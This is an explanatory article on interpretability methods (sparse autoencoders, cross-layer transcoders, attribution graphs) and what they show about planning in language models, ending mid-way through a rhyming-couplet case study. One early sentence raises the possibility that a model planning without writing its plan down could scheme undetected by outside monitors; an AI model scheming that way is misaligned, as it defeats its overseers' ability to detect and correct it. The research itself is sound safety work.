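# Sparse features and attribution graphs as evidence of planning and intermediate reasoning in transformers

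## Sparse features, and what would count as planning

Sparse features and attribution graphs are tools for studying what a language model computes between reading a text and writing the next word. A sparse feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that appears in few texts and often matches something a person can name, such as a bridge, a city or a rhyme sound. An attribution graph is a diagram of how those features affected each other and the output for one text. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal workings. The graphs in their current form date from March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published two papers on its interpretability team's research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, one describing the method and one applying it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

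Much of the interest is in steps that never appear in the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in that procedure requires it to prepare for later tokens. Yet models write rhyming verse and answer questions that depend on an unstated fact. They might do this by planning or just by making a good choice at each step, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the finished text. The question also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting people who monitor it from outside.

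### How a transformer writes the next word

Hanna and Ameisen gave their models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant". The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens. If each word here is one token, the prompt has six tokens.

For every token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds an update to it, so whatever an early layer wrote stays there unless a later update cancels it. In GPT-J-6B, an open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) searched this model's 28 layers for traces of later words.

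A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. At "is", for example, it can bring in what earlier layers computed at "financial" and "records". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce an update. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's *neurons*.

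After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream **x** at the final position with a stored output vector **u** for each token *t* in its vocabulary. The dot product is that token's *logit*, a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}, \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

After "is", the model gives high scores to "a" and "an" as the next word. It adds one of them to the text and runs again to get the noun.

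This small gap between article and noun is enough to raise the question of planning. At "is", the model has to produce only an article, but the right article depends on a noun it has not yet written. A representation of "accountant" could form at "is" and help select "an". Because attention at later positions can still read what the layers computed at "is", the same representation could also help produce "accountant" one token later.

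### From neurons to sparse features

Such a representation has to be found among thousands of numbers. For years, single neurons seemed a poor place to look, though an obvious one, because a neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it fires on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

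The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Cammarata disputed in late 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, a network can give each concept its own direction and tolerate the slight interference. Each direction then involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions.

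Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their toy example, four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A with certainty and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

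Either way, the natural move is to stop reading neurons and look for directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large set of them, a *dictionary*, from activations that researchers record while the model reads ordinary text. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature *i* is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

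ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off until the match between **x** and the encoder's weights **w** passes a threshold. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up feature directions **d**, each in proportion to its activity, on top of a constant **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the average of a two-part loss:

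$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left part penalises bad reconstruction. The right part penalises feature activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. It includes the length of **d** because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match. For a single direction of length 1 considered alone, if **x** contains an amount *a* of it, then (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero when *a* is below λ/2. The description therefore omits weak components and somewhat understates strong ones.

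For the vector at "is" in the accountant prompt, the result might look like this, with labels and numbers that are purely illustrative:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + 12\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{accounting}} + 7\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{article comes next}} + 3\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{definition of a job}}$$

A researcher can now subtract 12 times the accounting direction from **x**, let the model continue from there, and see whether "an" becomes less likely. This experiment is an *intervention*, and most of the evidence about planning comes from interventions like it.

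Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss a good deal. Attribution graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input.

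Bricken and colleagues chose this dictionary-learning algorithm over stronger ones partly because a very strong algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read out. They also left open whether a model is in some basic sense made of features, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. The same doubt applies to every claim that a feature is a step in the model's own computation.

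Features are learned without labels, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. This was easy for feature 31,164,353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary, because its top passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name. The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Other labels require more judgement. Templeton and colleagues call one feature "transit infrastructure", though "crossings" would have fitted its top passages about as well, since they concern a railway bridge, an underwater tunnel and an aqueduct.

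A feature's label is a hypothesis that researchers can test. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade passages from 0 to 3 on how well they matched the proposed label. They also changed the feature's activity and checked whether the model's output changed to match the label. Hanna and Ameisen also examine a feature's effect on output, listing the vocabulary tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. If a feature fires on texts about bookkeeping and also raises the logit of "accountant", its label is better supported than if researchers had only the texts as evidence.

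### What would count as planning

People have used the word "planning" for findings of very different strength. At the weak end, researchers decode a later word from the model's activations before the model produces it, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict that word. Hanna and Ameisen object that this is little evidence of planning. If a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many tokens ahead even though the task needs no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

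They back this up with an experiment in which they gave models opening sentences from simple children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. With Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer on a scale where 1 is perfect; guessing among the four possible animals would score roughly 0.25. Next they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the animal should have switched. It switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tried, and in most cases it did not change at all. So a probe can predict the animal from a token's activations even when swapping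 those activations rarely produces the matching change in the output. The result is not conclusive, because the choice of animal might rest on information at several positions at once, and swapping one of them would then do little.

Hanna and Ameisen call the first half of their definition of latent planning "forward planning". Given an input of *n* tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that causes it to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. This condition on *k* excludes the next token, which every language model is designed to predict.

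An early representation that affects a later word is still not enough to count as planning. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well form a representation of Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital of Texas. The representation affects "Austin" without shaping the word before it, which looks more like retrieving a fact early than planning.

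The definition therefore also requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that *licenses* the later word, meaning words that prepare for it and that it fits. This is backward planning, since the model works back from the goal to the words before it. The accountant prompt can meet this requirement, because "an" fits "accountant" but not "bookkeeper". In Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing the article when the right one was "an", but had almost no effect when it was "a", presumably because "a" is much more common and the models fall back on it anyway.

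The alternative is *improvisation*, in which the model chooses the constrained word only on reaching it, and no earlier representation of that word shapes the text. The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" on all of these prompts. A model that has already written "a" can still finish with "a bookkeeper", which reads correctly on its own, so good output is weak evidence of a plan. Stronger evidence requires changing the supposed plan and checking how that affects both the target word and the words before it.

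Finding some change in those words is not enough, though, because almost any disturbance inside a model will alter its wording. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) split planning into forward and backward parts in much the same way, and they count backward planning as successful only if the words in between make the target more likely. They test this on rhyming couplets by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill the gap. If the model produces a word with the intended rhyme more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words were leading up to that rhyme.

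### History: look-ahead before 2025

Researchers were testing for look-ahead before attribution graphs existed. In 2023 Pal and colleagues tested how well they could predict tokens beyond the next one from a single residual-stream vector in GPT-J-6B. For example, they would take the vector at "in" from "Madison Square Garden is located in", transplant it into the model's run on an unrelated prompt, and check whether the model produced "New York City". With a receiving prompt trained for the purpose, they recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, against 20% for a guess from the frequencies of token pairs. This showed that the vector carried information about later tokens, but not why. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes things that don't help with the next token because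 they will help later. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the next token happens to help later too. To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which errors on later tokens could not adjust the computation at earlier positions, so that only breadcrumbs could arise. On an artificial task that required advance work, ordinary models did well and myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On real text, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a small gap compared with the loss of 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The small gap in GPT-2 is not clear evidence against planning, because a breadcrumb can also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A representation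 of "accountant" at "is" meets them, but it also helps the model pick "an" straight away, so Wu and colleagues would class it as a breadcrumb, and a myopic model could learn it.

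## How an attribution graph is built and tested

To test a supposed plan by changing it, a researcher has to know where it is in the model and which later steps depend on it. An attribution graph provides candidates for both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these graphs, mostly using a small 18-layer research model called 18L. One prompt in the paper is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so 18L can't simply have memorised the acronym. The graph should show how it collects the first letters instead.

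### Tracing effects through an MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the core of the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), where they worked out how to trace circuits with transcoders. Others had already proposed transcoders but had not explored them.

MLPs make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Suppose researchers have trained one SAE on the vectors that enter an MLP and another on the vectors that leave it, and want to know how an input feature for Polish surnames affects some output feature. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A ReLU neuron, for instance, responds to a small change only while its total input is positive. If the surname feature adds 1 to the neuron's input, the output rises by 1 when the rest of the text contributes 2, but stays at 0 when the rest contributes −2. The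 effect of one feature on the other therefore differs from text to text. Researchers can measure it on one text, but they learn little about whether it holds on others or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP. Its loss resembles an SAE's, with the MLP's output as the target for the transcoder's output, TC(**x**):

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

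All the nonlinear work now happens inside the features. An active feature *i* adds its direction **d** to the residual stream in proportion to its activity, and a feature *j* in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder weights, written **e** here. Apart from attention and some rescaling, which come up below, only addition lies between the two. At a single token, the direct contribution of *i* to the input of *j* is

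$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Only the activity of *i* changes.

Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of the open model Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and tried to interpret each one without knowing where it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

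A transcoder only imitates the MLP. Tracing a path through it shows how the transcoder computes its output from its input, but the MLP may compute its output differently. Most of the testing described below is needed because of this problem.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, now called a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They use it because models often amplify the same information at several layers. In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer to represent this, while a CLT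 can do it with one. This makes the graphs shorter, but it can also merge a chain of steps that the model does carry out into a single step.

At layer ℓ, the encoder turns the residual stream **x** into a vector **a** of feature activations:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP's output **y** by adding up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

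$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The estimate for layer 3, for example, combines features from layers 1, 2 and 3, and each of those layers has its own decoder matrix for writing to layer 3. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

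$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\left\|\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first loss penalises errors in the estimated MLP outputs. In the second, the vector **W** concatenates all the decoder directions of feature *i*, and the constants λ and *c* set the strength and shape of the penalty. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and then flattens out, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features, whereas the SAE penalty keeps growing with activity.

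The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features across all layers, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. On average, 88 features are active on a token in 18L and 235 in Haiku. The reconstruction error, relative to the MLP outputs and averaged over layers, is about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features.

A CLT takes a lot of compute to train because it has so many decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

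### The replacement model and its local version

Researchers build the *replacement model* by using a CLT in place of the original model's MLPs. At each layer, they compute the CLT features and overwrite the MLP's output with the CLT's estimate. Attention works as usual.

A simple check is whether the replacement model picks the same next token as the original. With the 10-million-feature CLT, it matched 18L on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the researchers used only random snippets on which 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher on unfiltered text. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, because each layer's features receive inputs already distorted by earlier substitutions, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

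A substitute that often picks another word can't explain why the original picked this one. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. It uses the CLT features too, with two additions:

- It copies the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt, along with the normalisation denominators. These are the numbers by which a transformer divides the residual stream to keep its scale under control before a layer reads it.
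- At every token and layer, it adds an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate.

The first addition matters for tracing because it holds attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, so the effects of features add up. Normally both depend on the whole residual stream, and a change in one feature would alter how much all the others count. The second addition makes the activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

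The local model matches the original by construction, because the error terms correct whatever the CLT gets wrong. Even a useless CLT would produce the same match, so the match is not evidence of the CLT's quality. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the two models still agree after both are perturbed.

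### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for each active feature at each position, for the error terms, and for the likeliest next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of a source *s* on a target *t*. When the source is a feature, it is the source's activation times a *virtual weight*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

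The weight is virtual because it appears nowhere in the original model's list of parameters. Researchers calculate it by adding up every route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder that doesn't pass through another feature:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

The sum runs over the layers between source and target because a CLT feature writes to each of them. The matrix *J* accounts for the paths from source to target, which may stay in the residual stream at one token or move to a later token through attention. If source and target are at the same token and no path goes through attention, *J* only rescales, and the formula reduces to a dot product like the one Dunefsky and colleagues used. Error nodes affect later nodes in the same way, but they have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops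 there.

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

If a feature receives 3 from one node and 1 from another, its input is 4. If 4 is above the feature's threshold, its activation is also 4, and the graph accounts for all of it.

A single backward pass from a target, the same kind of calculation that training uses to get gradients, gives all of the target's incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that earlier researchers who built circuits from SAE features had to either delete features one at a time, which is slow, or use a rough estimate from gradients. Transcoder edges are exact, but only for the local replacement model.

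In the acronym graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for that word. These feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D" and "say A", and those feed a "say DAG" feature. Features that fire inside acronyms also promote the answer. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

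### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the part that matters, researchers need to know how much each node affects the output through all the paths that lead from it. Here is a very small graph with made-up numbers. Feature f1 has an activation of 2 and gets all its input from the prompt. It sends 3 to feature f2, and an error node sends f2 another 1. The logit receives 2 from f2 and 0.5 directly from f1. (Since f1 has an activation of 2, its virtual weights are 1.5 to f2 and 0.25 to the logit.)

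The calculation starts by turning each target's incoming edges into shares that add up to 1:

| Target | Source | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | prompt | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| f2 | f1 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| f2 | error | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| logit | f2 | 2 | 2/2.5 = 0.8 |
| logit | f1 | 0.5 | 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 |

A path's strength is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the logit is the total strength of all the paths from it. Feature f1 has a direct path of strength 0.2 and a path through f2 of strength 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its influence is 0.8. The error node has only the path through f2, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. f1 has the same influence as f2, even though its direct edge to the logit is only a quarter as strong, because f1 also supplies most of f2's input.

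For a full graph, let *A* now stand for the matrix of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The matrix *A* covers paths of one step, *A*² paths of two steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence of every node on every other:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The series is finite because the graph has no loops. In the small example, the longest path has three steps, from the prompt through f1 and f2 to the logit, so *A*⁴ is zero. The logit's row of *B* contains 0.8 each for the prompt, f1 and f2, and 0.2 for the error node.

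The shares leave out the edges' signs, so a feature that suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it, and two large edges that cancel both count in full. High influence is a reason to examine a node, and the original edges show whether it promotes or suppresses the output.

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the logits and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping those that account for about 98% of the influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and around one in 500 edges. They chose the thresholds by hand so that a person could read the graphs.

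A graph explains less when more of it leads back to error nodes, and two scores measure this. The *completeness score* is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from something other than an error node. The *replacement score* is stricter because it counts only influence that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In the small example, the replacement score is 0.8, since f1 gets all its input from the prompt.

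Graphs with similar completeness scores can have different replacement scores. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", a 10-million-feature CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

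Pruning lowers the scores because the pruned nodes then count as errors. In the graph for another invented acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A looser threshold of 95% raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to read.

### Grouping features by hand

Many of the 55 remaining nodes do nearly the same thing. For example, three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. These differences don't matter here because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge features like these into a *supernode*. The boxes in their simplified diagrams are supernodes, and so are the targets of most of their interventions.

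Some grouping is hard to avoid, because dictionaries often divide a concept more finely than an explanation needs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. An analyst studying only one of them would see only part of the mechanism.

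Researchers group features into supernodes by hand because no automatic clustering method they tried was good enough, and this leaves room for wishful grouping. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode holds features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their study of Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) guard against wishful grouping by fixing the labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention. This stops them from regrouping features to fit a result, but the initial grouping can still be plausible and wrong.

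### Interventions and constrained patching

A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because all its edges come from the substitute model. To test it, researchers change a supernode's features while the original model runs, then look at the effects on later features and the output.

A cross-layer feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2, 3 and so on. Adding a change to the feature's output at each of these layers as the model runs can count the change twice. In the original model, what happens at layer 3 may be partly a result of what happened at layer 2, so the change at layer 2 may already have altered layer 3 before anything is added there.

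Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers and take the MLP outputs that they recorded there during a normal run. To multiply the activation of feature *s* by a factor *M*, they set the MLP output at each layer in the range to

$$\mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a_s\,\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$$

Setting *M* = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting *M* = −1 reverses it. The MLP outputs in the range are then fixed, so they can't affect one another. After the last layer of the range, the model's own MLPs run normally on the changed input. Attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run.

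Some of an attribution graph's predictions can't fail when tested by intervention. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of some word. If B reads the residual stream before the model's own MLPs start running, the change in B's input after an intervention on A comes from multiplying A's decoders by B's encoder, which is also how the edge from A to B was computed. The result will therefore match the graph whatever the model would normally do. Checking whether C and the word also change is a real test, because those effects have to pass through the original MLPs. Partly for this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

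In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another leads from Jordan's name to features about basketball. If the paths are separate, disabling one should make "basketball" less likely but have little effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when they suppressed the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" supernodes in turn. The small effect on the other path is as informative as the drop in the probability of "basketball", because general damage to the model could also have caused that drop.

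Setting features to zero often does little, so the researchers commonly set them to negative values. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say A" supernode by −1 barely changed the output, and the effect was clear only at −5. They think larger changes are needed because features capture only part of a mechanism. They also choose where the patching range ends by finding the largest effect on the output. With both the strength and the range to adjust, some effect is fairly easy to find, so the size of an effect at the best setting is weaker evidence than its pattern.

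Another method, *iterative patching*, recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond to the change. It captures more of the effects, but each round of encoding and decoding adds error.

### How well the graphs predict the model

Single examples can't show how often the graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 18L. In one, they took 20 prompts, deleted each graph's features one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. So the graphs are fairly good at ranking how strongly features affect each other, though some of the agreement may be automatic because the test used constrained patching.

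In another test, researchers deleted features and measured how the model's next-word predictions changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edges to the logit, which predicted it better than its activation alone. This supports pruning the graph by influence.

In a much harsher test, the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer on, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction drifted gradually, while the size of the change could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the local model holds its normalisation denominators fixed. Larger dictionaries did slightly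 worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct activations better.

A single edge between nearby layers deserves more trust than a long chain, and a claim that depends on a chain needs its own intervention. Matching the original model's outputs more closely may not make the graph more reliable either. A joint post by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations describes an experiment on GPT-2 in which further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

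Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried on Haiku. That figure is their own judgement, and it measures something different from the 50% match between 18L and its replacement. Their published cases come from the successes, so a good case can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often Haiku uses it.

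Some failures have a clear cause. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, Haiku refused. In the graph, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like it.

Another cause is harder to spot because the graph looks complete. By default, the graph includes only active features, but a feature can also matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression helps explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one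 of the two.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath liken it to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, a graph for one poem may reveal a plan for one rhyme, but researchers need to study many poems to find out whether the model usually plans.

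### Tools for open models

Outsiders cannot use Anthropic's own CLTs without access to 18L or Haiku. The open-source library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and Piotrowski developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, applies the method to models that anyone can download. A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library builds the graph by working back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. It uses iterative patching by default, so anyone repeating Anthropic's experiments has to select constrained patching.

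The website Neuronpedia lets people use circuit-tracer in a browser without programming. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote their post.

A model needs transcoders before anyone can graph it, and this is now the main limit on coverage. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in the main public index of Python software, lists most of the sets available for version 0.5.0. Decode Research's *Releases* page, from the group that now maintains the library, adds one for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which became usable in April 2026, and some cross-layer sets for Gemma 3. Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters:

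| Model family | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270M to 27B | per-layer, some cross-layer |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 8B Instruct | per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1B | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | cross-layer |

For several of these models only per-layer transcoders exist, so their graphs will tend to have longer paths and leave more of the computation in error nodes than Anthropic's. The gap may be modest, since Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that in tests on GPT-2, CLTs generally did better even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Researchers who want a CLT for another model can train one with the open library *CLT-Forge* (2026).

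The software can also distort a graph. In January 2026 Decode Research fixed a bug that had made error nodes too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The error calculation for skip transcoders had left out their extra linear connection from input to output. The affected graphs make the models look harder to explain than they are. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that Neuronpedia could also make graphs with nodes for attention, so far only for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

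## A rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known attribution-graph evidence of planning comes from a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Haiku picked the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

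The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a poem about a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model could do both. If it improvises, it ignores the rhyme until the last word, then picks a word that fits both the rhyme and the line so far. If it plans, it comes up with a possible last word before starting the line, then writes a line in which that word fits. Improvising is riskier because the model may write a line that no rhyming word can finish.

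According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan. They expected it to improvise, and thought the graph would have two parallel paths, one for the sense of the last word and one for its rhyme. In the comments on the forum version of the summary, one reader found it shocking that the researchers had doubted planning, given how well models had rhymed since GPT-2. A team member replied that they had not ruled out planning in general, but that it had not been the obvious explanation for poetry until they saw the evidence. Because the researchers expected improvisation, they were at least unlikely to label features as plans out of wishful thinking.

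### The graph for "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the output "rabbit". An important group of features turned out to be active on the newline token, the line break after "grab it,". At that point Haiku has not written any of the second line. The main path has three steps:

1. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, excite features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
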